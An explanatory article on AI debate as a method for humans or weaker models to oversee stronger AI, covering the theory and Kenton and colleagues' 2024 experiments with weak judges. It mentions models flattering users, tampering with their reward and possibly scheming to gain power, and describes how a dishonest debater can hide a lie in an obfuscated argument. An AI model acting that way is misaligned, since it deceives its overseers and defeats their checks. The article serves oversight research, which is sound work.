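# Zachary Kenton on AI debate as a way to oversee stronger AI systems: promise and limits

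## What AI debate is and what the theory promises

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people who check their work. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides who wins. Training uses the verdict as the reward, so each debater gets better at winning. The method assumes that honesty is the best way to win, because an equally capable opponent has an incentive to expose a lie.

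Zachary Kenton is a research scientist in AI safety at Google DeepMind, with a 2017 doctorate in theoretical physics and earlier research posts in Oxford and Montreal. He has presented his position on debate mainly in joint papers. He builds on theory developed by colleagues, above all Geoffrey Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen.

Developers train current models partly with human feedback. People rate the outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Other tasks are too hard for them to do but easy to judge. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, for example, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Human feedback becomes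 unreliable when people can neither do the work nor judge it, because the flaw is too subtle or the work is too long. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions of dollars, but having experts read every line of every training draft would be ruinously expensive.

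Scalable oversight refers to training methods that use AI help to keep feedback accurate in such cases. Google DeepMind's safety team prefers the term "amplified oversight" and aims for supervision close to what a human would give if they fully understood all the reasons behind the system's output. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) explain why errors in the feedback matter. They cite evidence that language models that learn to exploit a faulty training signal by flattering the user can go on to tamper with their own reward. They also raise the hypothesis that stronger models could go on to scheme, behaving well in training in order to gain power later.

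### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses.

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent can't think of another statement that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. A full justification, covering every beach and temperature, would be an enormous tree of points and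 counterpoints. The debate follows a single path through that tree, which the agents choose because it is where they most disagree. If both agents are strong players, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice who doesn't understand the moves in Go can learn which of two masters is better by watching one game and counting the score.

The theory depends on the central claim of the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this holds, they hope that at every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training by self-play will find such equilibria, and that debaters at equilibrium will be about as capable as AI trained with no safety measures. They say that whether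 the central claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how much debate could help a weak judge. They replaced the human judge with a simple algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions. With a proposed answer to check, it can handle the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to verify. With an opponent, the question becomes whether Alice has a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge still sides with her. This is written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question and *H* the judge. Each further turn adds another "there is" (∃) or "for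 every" (∀). If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, optimal debaters let the judge decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it has to run.

Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below one million, when the true number is 78,498. She must also say how many lie below 500,000, which fixes her count for the upper half. Since her total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, Bob points again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to check some addition and test whether that one number is prime, instead of testing a million numbers. Irving and colleagues offer all this as an analogy and do not expect real training to reach everything in PSPACE, but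 they take from it that the judge need not be the bottleneck.

The paper's one experiment used images instead of language. The judge, a neural network, had to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, while seeing only a few pixels of each. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% from four. Irving and colleagues then let two debaters see the whole image and take turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit, and the other for a false digit that it had to name at the start. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the dishonest debater could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed.

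The honest side's success depended heavily on making the liar commit to one answer. When the liar could change its story during the game and win with any wrong guess by the judge, the honest side's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment is far from a test of debate as a training method. The debaters learned nothing, and each one searched through 10,000 simulated continuations before every move, with full access to the judge's network. They also argued by revealing pixels, which can't be false the way sentences can. The results show that honesty has an edge in a toy game between nearly optimal players.

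### Obfuscated arguments

To play optimally in the prime-counting debate, an honest Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count. That is easy below one million, but no computer could work it out for numbers with hundreds of digits. The theorem holds only because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real models have limited computing power, which a dishonest opponent can exploit.

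A dishonest debater can exploit it with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many hard parts that an honest opponent of limited ability cannot find the flawed one. Suppose Alice rests a false conclusion on 1,000 subclaims, each as hard to check as factoring a very large number, and only one is wrong. Bob may know that the conclusion is false, but he still has to name the wrong subclaim, and a guess gives him one chance in a thousand. The judge cannot simply side with Bob whenever he says there must be an error somewhere, because he could then defeat a correct argument with 1,000 hard parts by saying the same thing.

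*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that obfuscation arose naturally in experiments Beth Barnes reported in 2020, and takes this as a sign that debates in some settings will tend toward it. Obfuscation directly undercuts the central claim made for debate in 2018, because refuting a lie can take exponentially more computation than telling it.

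### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixed this for a large class of problems with "doubly efficient" debate, in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation and the judge does far less work than the debaters. They model human judgement as an oracle, complexity theorists' term for a black box that anyone can question but nobody can look inside.

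Take a computation of 1,000 steps, each small enough for a person to check. A step might be an addition, or a decision about whether some study has an obvious flaw. The simplest version of the protocol then runs like this:

1. Alice writes out the results of all 1,000 steps in order.
2. Bob goes through them and, if he finds a mistake, names its location, say step 412.
3. The judge looks up step 412 and the earlier results that it depends on, and checks that one step. If it is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins. If Bob names nothing, Alice's final answer stands.

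If every step in Alice's argument follows from the ones before it, her final answer is correct, so a false answer means at least one step is false. Bob finds that step by redoing the work, which takes him about as much effort as solving the problem honestly. If Alice is honest, any step Bob points to will hold up. The judge reads only the step Bob picks and never the other 999. The protocol makes this possible through cross-examination, in which the judge can look up selected parts of the transcript and question independent copies of a debater that cannot coordinate their answers.

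For a computation of *T* steps, the theorem says the honest debater's running time is proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge's time is proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of one question to the human, and the number of such questions stays constant. Going from 1,000 steps to a million therefore multiplies the honest debater's work by roughly 2,000 and doubles the judge's, while the human answers no more questions. This holds even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power, so the theorem turns the 2018 slogan about lying into a mathematical statement, within its assumptions.

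Because people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to judgements that come with a probability. In their example, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning and excludes one study as methodologically flawed. Alice has to state how likely a human rater is to agree, say three in four. If Bob challenges her, the question goes to a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her figure. Tiny errors in such figures can add up over a long computation, so the theorem assumes a bound, *K*, on how much the final result can shift when the probabilities of the human answers shift a little. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*.

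With the constants printed in the protocol and *K* equal to 1, settling one disputed step takes roughly 20 million sampled judgements. Constants in proofs like this are usually loose, and the version the authors formalised in the proof checker Lean has different ones. The number of judgements is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

Complexity theorists have long had protocols in which a weak verifier checks the claims of a single, much stronger prover, without an opponent. These protocols need a task with an exact mathematical definition, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorems behind them fail once the computation consults a black box such as human judgement. Debate avoids this problem by having two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returns to a single prover and extends efficient proofs of that kind to some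 computations that do consult a black box, so theorists are still working out how much of the job requires a second debater.

Doubly-efficient debate requires long arguments, because Alice has to write out her whole argument, down to steps that a human could judge. For a model that writes software, this means documentation so complete that it answers every plausible criticism in advance, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a significant sacrifice. A strong model might have a far shorter argument that would satisfy another strong model, but the length of the human-judgeable argument is still what bounds the honest side's effort. Some results that a very capable system reaches may have no human-checkable argument of manageable length, and the 2023 paper leaves that case open. It also leaves open what happens when the human is wrong about some of the steps. Irving and colleagues had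 already worried in 2018 about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe rather than by whether its logic holds.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol is designed to restore short debates without allowing obfuscation. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each and no longer has to find the flawed one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way.

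In the example of 1,000 hard subclaims with a single flaw among them, Bob can't find the flaw, so he gives the subclaims low probabilities and the argument as a whole fails. To rescue it, Alice has to point to a probability that is wrong, but she doesn't know which one is, because in hiding the flaw from Bob she has also hidden it from herself. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, likewise describe a protocol in which the liar loses because of her own obfuscation. By contrast, an honest Alice who can support her subclaims picks one that Bob has rated too low and shows that his probability is wrong.

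Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can win this game against any dishonest estimator. They also prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with effort comparable to the prover's, because he can always produce probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth. The proof constructs this estimator by playing the prover repeatedly against herself, which requires her strategy to be fixed before his.

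A "suitable" argument meets a condition they call stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have large effects on the conclusion. Many sound arguments fail this condition. Suppose a proof needs all of its 1,000 subclaims to be true. If Bob gives each a 99% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%, and a sound proof loses the debate. If the conclusion needed only most of the subclaims to be true, the same doubts would barely change its probability. In software terms, Alice does better with many tests than with one long, fragile chain of reasoning.

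Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that requiring stability is reasonable where human judgements are fuzzy, since an argument that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims deserves suspicion anyway. They also stress that without stability, the protocol rejects some true claims, but the estimator can still beat false ones. This is the safer way to fail, but it could make the protocol much less useful, and nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

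In a forum comment, Irving says another requirement is that Alice know how to answer the claims correctly. He adds that experiments on scalable oversight since the original work have been too underpowered to detect obfuscation. The theorists therefore have a remedy, but the size of the problem in modern language models is still unmeasured.

### What a debate theorem guarantees

In a discussion under Google DeepMind's August 2024 research summary, a critic asked why the theory can assume an honest strategy, since developers who had one could ask it the question directly and skip the debate. The safety team replied that a debate theorem shows that if the game is set up in a certain way, answering honestly will do better than any other strategy. For instance, penalising debaters who contradict themselves under cross-examination gives honest ones an advantage, so one should expect training to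 push towards honesty.

This is a fair answer, but it depends heavily on training. A theorem of this kind identifies the winning strategy without showing that a given model has learned it or that the usual training algorithms will find it. Kenton and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only when the debaters have converged in training on the signal from the weak judge. A model that has only been prompted to debate has not been through that process, so it may overlook the decisive flaw or argue badly for the truth. The team's own experiments that year used prompted models as a proxy for the trained debaters that the theory describes.

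## The 2024 study: prompted debaters and weaker judges

Until mid-2024, researchers had tested debate between language models mainly on one reading task. The results were encouraging, but the judge was weaker than the debaters only because the researchers had hidden the text from it. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether debate also helps a judge that sees everything the debaters see but is less capable.

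### The reading task

The closest earlier study is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). It drew on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, and used only the questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (word fragments). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate. Debaters could quote the story, and a tool marked a quote as verified if it matched the text.

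Without help, model judges picked the right answer 48% of the time, no better than chance, and human judges 60%. After reading a debate, they reached 76% and 88%. Khan and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent and the judge questions it. With consultancy, model judges reached 54% and human judges 78%. When the researchers selected the AI's arguments for persuasiveness, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. This is a good sign for debate, because training a model to win debates means training it to persuade.

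It is less clear how much the arguing itself contributed. Model judges did better when they saw only quotes than when they saw quotes and arguments together, since free prose made it easier for the dishonest side to mislead them. Extra rounds didn't raise accuracy either. Kenton and colleagues suspect that pointing out an opponent's errors may give no advantage on QuALITY, though this is the main thing debate is supposed to add. They also doubt that people supervising superhuman AI will have a similar tool for certifying quotes.

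Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their strong and weak models differed only in access to information. They reported a few results on questions with no hidden information, but only with the same model as both judge and debaters. In those tests, debate did no better than asking the model directly.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues built nine tasks from existing question sets. They took 128 questions for each and gave every question two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

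| Kind of task | Question sets | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | QuALITY; BoolQ (true-or-false questions about Wikipedia articles); a version of GPQA in which an expert's explanation serves as the article | The question and answers, but not the article |
| No hidden information | MMLU (school and college subjects); GSM8K (grade-school maths); PrOntoQA (formal logic); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods); GPQA (very hard science questions) | Everything the debaters see |
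| Images | MMMU (college-level questions with pictures) | Everything the debaters see |

The second row was the main addition. In one of its maths questions, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she will take to read 120 pages. The two possible answers are short computer programs, only one of which produces the right number. A judge that picks the wrong program has all the information it needs but lacks the skill to use it. This is closer to the problem people would face with a superhuman system, which would reason better than they do as well as have access to more documents.

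Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so the image task had no judge weaker than the debaters. The study took about 5 million model calls. All four models are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would perform in the same roles.

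In a debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. They wrote simultaneously and saw only each other's arguments from earlier rounds. For each turn, the model produced four drafts and chose the one it rated most persuasive. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and the judge read only the finished arguments.

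In the consultancy runs, Kenton and colleagues tested every question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. They meant this to simulate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that this makes consultancy easy to beat, because half the advice the judge gets is deliberately bad.

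The tougher comparison is direct question answering, in which the judge answers without help from a stronger model. On the hidden-article tasks, Kenton and his colleagues added a second baseline in which the judge could read the full article, to see how well it could do with all the information.

### Debate against the judge working alone

Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task when the consultant's side was assigned. The result is least certain for images, where Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in the main text but list it as an exception in an appendix.

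When judges could not see the article, debate also beat direct question answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. But all the judges, even the weak ones, did best when they could read the article themselves. Debate between two stronger models therefore recovered only some of the missing information, and a developer who could show the judge the article would have no reason to hold a debate instead.

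When nothing was hidden, the outcome depended on the judge.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If debate makes no difference, swapping the "debate" and "alone" results on any question shouldn't matter. Kenton and colleagues randomly made such swaps 10,000 times and counted how often the gap was as large as the real one. For GPT-3.5 this happened about 4% of the time, under their 5% threshold.

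This is weak evidence that debate helps. Only GPT-3.5 showed a statistically significant benefit from debate, and with four judges each tested at the 5% level, there is up to a 20% chance that at least one result is significant by luck.

Kenton and colleagues put little weight on the top and bottom rows of the table. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. The most informative judges are therefore GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and they conclude that debate helped these two slightly or not at all. On the image task, the difference between debate and the judge answering alone was also not significant (p = 0.11), and the judge was again as strong as the debaters.

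### Letting the AI choose its side

Assigning sides at random makes for a clean experiment, but no one would train a model that way, because a model in training chooses its own answer. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the AI choose which answer to argue for, and argued that this can work even with an AI that may be scheming, as long as it is trained to be as convincing as possible.

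Kenton and colleagues tested this format and added a counterpart, open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to defend the opposite. They reused existing arguments for both formats. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, then kept the consultancies in which its assigned side matched its own answer. For debates, they marked the debater defending that answer as the protagonist. The model's direct answers were correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% with nothing hidden and 71% with images.

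Overall accuracy is misleading here because the model is usually right. A judge that believed everything the consultant said would score 88% on the hidden-article tasks, but it would reward right and wrong answers equally. Training can only steer a model towards the truth if wrong answers get lower rewards, so the judge has to catch the stronger model's mistakes.

In open consultancy, the judges were about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training on their verdicts would risk reinforcing the model's existing mistakes. In open debate, they agreed with the AI's choice less often and were much better at spotting a wrong one, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

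The more often the AI is right, the more the judge's errors on its right answers lower overall accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on a share *c* of questions, and the judge decides correctly on a share *a* of those and a share *b* of the rest. The judge's overall accuracy is *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. When *c* is 88%, the judge needs to gain more than seven points on the AI's wrong answers to make up for one point lost on its right ones. When *c* is 71%, about two and a half points are enough.

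On questions about an article hidden from the judge, where the AI was right most often, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equally accurate for the strongest judge, but weaker judges were still more accurate with open consultancy. Someone who only wants one question answered might reasonably prefer the consultant. The case for open debate is its use as a training signal, and that case is stronger on questions the AI often gets wrong.

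The first published version of these results understated the accuracy of open consultancy because the code that selected the consultant's side used the weak judge's own answer instead of the consultant's. Kenton and colleagues found the bug after Roger questioned the numbers, and revised the plots in July 2024. After the correction, open debate compares less favorably with open consultancy on accuracy, but judges still catch more of the AI's errors in open debate.

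Those errors also tend to occur on difficult questions. Judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when the experimenters had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong when it chooses are harder than average, whereas random assignment spreads wrong answers over easy and hard questions. Oversight is most needed on hard questions, so the results with assigned answers probably make consultancy look slightly better than it is. Kenton and colleagues would like to try a version of open debate in which both debaters choose their answers and may choose the same one.

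### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

For debate to work as a training method, judges should become more accurate as debaters get better at winning. Kenton and colleagues did not train any debaters, so they could only approximate this test by comparing models of different strength. They used five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one using a single draft and the other the best of four. They sampled 512 pairings, had each side write only an opening argument, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to pick the winners.

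From the wins and losses they calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If debater *i* has rating *E*ᵢ and debater *j* has rating *E*ⱼ, the expected chance that *i* wins is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ⱼ − *E*ᵢ) / 500))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning. With a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.2, so the power of ten is about 0.63 and the chance of winning is 1/1.63, or about 61%. Khan and colleagues divided by 400 instead of 500, so the same lead gives a 64% chance in their study.

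A second calculation treated each model as two players, one arguing for right answers and one for wrong answers. All five debaters had a higher rating when they argued for the right answer. This fits the hope behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But opening arguments contain no refutation, so the test shows only that true answers are easier to defend. Khan and colleagues had found that the honest side's advantage grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues saw a slight trend like this when articles were hidden, and no clear trend when nothing was hidden.

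The link between debaters' ratings and judge accuracy was also small. When the article was hidden from the judge, higher-rated debaters did lead to more accurate verdicts. When nothing was hidden, the debaters' ratings were closer together and the choice of debater mattered less. A judge that can work on the question on its own presumably depends less on what the debaters say. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the stronger effect found by Khan and colleagues may not carry over well to tasks other than QuALITY.

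The main version of this analysis also had no weak judge, since the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater it rated. Kenton and his colleagues repeated the analysis with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge and got broadly similar results. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, possibly because models rate text from their own family more highly, in which case the ratings partly measure how similar a debater's writing is to the judge's.

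### Extra rounds and extra drafts

Kenton and colleagues then varied the set-up. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the judge's accuracy. Whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn also made little difference, even though writing in turn gives one of them the last word. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't help, and asking it to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or made it less accurate. Judges also tended to favour an answer because of its position, more so in debates than in the other formats. Kenton and colleagues randomised the order of the answers, so the bias remained but didn't favour the right answer overall.

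They call the result on rounds a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. Debate is meant to improve on two separate statements by letting each side answer the other, so if the judge does just as well after the opening statements, the answers aren't adding anything. They leave open the possibility that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better. The finding has since held up with prompted models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic tasks, where a single independent critique supplied most of the benefit.

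Best-of-four sampling, which picks the most persuasive of four drafts, was the closest the study came to training. Like training on a judge's verdicts, it makes persuasive arguments more common, though on a small scale and without changing the model. It seemed to raise the debater's Elo rating, but judges were not substantially more accurate than with a single draft. Kenton and colleagues count this as another mildly negative sign, since winning more often should have come with better verdicts.

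The proxy is loose, though, because four drafts allow very little optimisation and the debater chose among them using its own rating of their persuasiveness, with no feedback from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Gould and colleagues that used the same kind of proxy. In that study, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

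Kenton and colleagues also described what would have been strong evidence for debate in 2024. Judges would have done significantly better with a debate than alone, and on the hidden-article tasks they would have matched or beaten judges who could read the article. The study found neither, and overall they called the results "weakly promising signs" for debate. They proposed training the debaters as future work.

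## Why weak judges gained little from debate

Kenton and colleagues suspected that the main problem was how the judges had been trained. Developers fine-tune language models largely on direct questions, and choose between fine-tuning methods partly by the resulting models' scores on question-answering tests. Users seldom ask a chatbot to read two conflicting arguments and name the winner. The judges may therefore have had plenty of practice at answering questions but very little at judging debates, which would give an advantage to a judge working alone. Kenton and colleagues thought limited fine-tuning on debates might be enough to fix this.

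Kenton and colleagues didn't fine-tune a judge, so the explanation that the task was unfamiliar to the judges remained a guess. One of their results is mild evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, because six worked examples in the prompt should have made the task more familiar but didn't help. They also cite a 2023 update from Anthropic that reported promising results on QuALITY with a trained judge, but that project trained the debaters too, so it's hard to tell how much the judge's training contributed.

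### Twenty-four failed debates

To see how judges went wrong, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that ended in the wrong verdict, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA.

In a PrOntoQA problem, the task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of others, such as "Fae is a cat". Each of the two possible answers is a chain of reasoning, and the wrong one is a copy of the right one with "is" and "is not" swapped. The flaw is visible and each step is small, so the honest debater's job should be easy. In 11 of the 12 failures, the judge made a logical error, and in the other the honest debater argued badly. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge still decided for the opponent.

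The TruthfulQA failures had more varied causes. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them to suit its answer. In two debates the honest side argued poorly, and in two others the dishonest side got an inattentive judge to look at only part of the question. One failure came from a logical error by the judge, and no judge could have settled the last question without outside information.

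Across the two tasks, the judge was at fault in 14 failures, the honest debater in three and the question in seven. This supports the suspicion about judges, but the judge in all 24 debates was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, so the analysis doesn't show how a weaker judge fails. Because it covers only failures, it also can't show how often judges make good use of a flaw that a debater points out.

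The logic failures are also awkward for the theory, because doubly-efficient debate reduces the whole dispute to one small step and relies on the judge to check that step correctly.

### Step-by-step reasoning and honest debaters

In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, telling judges to reason before giving a verdict made no difference or lowered their accuracy. The instruction should have helped if the judges were failing because of bad logic. The researchers guess that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning disregards the debaters' reasoning, which may be better, but they didn't test this.

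They also caution that the debaters may have been poor at defending false answers, because developers had trained all of these models to be honest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) likewise found that AI debaters persuade better when they argue for what they believe. This can't explain why debate helped so little, though, because a debater that defends a false answer poorly makes the judge's job easier, and the judges might have done worse against a better one. Consultants that had to defend the wrong answer had the same handicap, so its effect on the comparison between debate and consultancy is unclear. Kenton and colleagues would like to repeat the study with "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to be honest or harmless.

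### The August 2024 plan

Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan were blunter in their August 2024 summary of the work of Google DeepMind's safety team. They wrote that the debaters' arguments seemed quite good, but that the models were "not very good at judging debates". They also noted that debate should, in theory, help a judge about as much as showing it the hidden article, but that it had helped less.

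The team planned to train model judges to imitate human judges better, then train the debaters on those judges' verdicts and check whether the gaps closed. A reader asked what would happen once the arguments were too hard for any human judge to set a good example. The team replied that it used model judges to speed up experiments, and that it expected people to judge debates when a developer aligns a real model. It would want far more validation before letting models take over that role. The plan therefore depends heavily on how well people judge debates.

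The same reader suggested that the results might also be weak because the judges had already seen the test questions during training, which would leave debate little to add. The team doubted that anyone had checked this in depth, but replied that it couldn't be the main cause, because no method came near 100% accuracy and so the judges could not have memorised everything. This is a fair reply, but partial memorisation would still reduce how much debate could help.

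### Trusting the stronger model

Kenton and colleagues had acknowledged that assigned-side consultancy was an easy baseline for debate to beat. Open consultancy was a harder one, and Fabien Roger, who had proposed it, commented on the results under their forum post. He pointed out that on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, a judge weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro would have scored higher by accepting whatever answer the consultant chose. The judge had good reason to be suspicious, since it couldn't know that the consultant was honest, but its suspicion made it less accurate.

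Kenton called this a good point, and it led him to the bug in the code. With the bug fixed, weak judges in open consultancy were roughly as accurate as the consultant answering alone. He conceded it was "kinda bad" that open debate did worse. But he defended scoring the judge's verdict rather than the consultant's answer, arguing that the verdict is the feedback a consultant would receive in training.

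Roger didn't dispute that the judges missed the consultant's errors. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes when the model probably knows better than its supervisors, and he doesn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. He most wanted an experiment that trained a consultant to be as convincing as possible while letting it pick its side. The consultant might keep arguing for what it believes, or it might drift towards false answers that are easier to defend. The 2024 data can't show which would happen, because nobody trained the consultants. The disagreement is largely about when supervisors can assume that the model knows the answer.

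### Judges who lack the concepts

Better training won't help a judge who can't grasp the ideas in dispute. Under the August 2024 summary, a commenter imagined an inventor with a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. A sceptic tells a boss that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but the boss has never heard of the principle. The inventor plugs something in, the box produces a little electricity, and the boss believes the inventor.

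Shah replied that the sceptic can break the claim into parts, for instance that people have tested the principle many times, that the tests mostly confirm it, and that scientists overwhelmingly accept it. The inventor has to dispute one of these, and the debate continues on that part alone until it reaches something concrete, such as the outcome of an experiment the boss can run. The boss doesn't have to understand the rest of the argument. The commenter objected that no practical number of experiments would rule out every such machine unless the boss understood abstractions like entropy.

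Shah accepted that debate in its most ambitious form assumes a judge who can understand any concept, given enough time and explanation. He didn't expect the gap between judge and debaters to be so large that this assumption fails. He would also want to keep the gap small by building up alignment in stages, so that no judge has to oversee a system far more capable than itself.

The decomposition in his example depends partly on scientific consensus. Shah thought a larger debate could probably do without that consensus, but he found it harder to say what such a debate would look like. People overseeing a superhuman AI would have to do without it, because the AI would know things that no trusted authority had confirmed. Breaking an argument into small steps also only helps if the judge gets those steps right, and in the PrOntoQA failures Gemini 1.5 Pro had the disputed step in front of it and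 still chose wrongly.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) gives better evidence about how judges respond to an objection. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal had one model write a solution and argue for it. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. Neither side had to defend an assigned answer. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same solution but no critic. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids, and did not train any of the models on the outcome.

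They scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", precision (*P*) is the share of solutions given that verdict that deserve it, and recall (*R*) is the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and the judge calls every solution correct. Its accuracy is 70%, but its F1 is about 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

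| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution itself (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
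| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |

The last column comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judges nearly always worked through the solution themselves. In the other two, they checked less when a critic was present and summarised its objection as if it were testimony. Those critics were also no better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so they had little to offer. Where debate helped, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's own.

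Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the judge's rate of approving wrong ones fell by 7 to 10 points, while its rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. This is a better result than open debate produced in 2024, when judges caught more errors but also rejected more correct answers.

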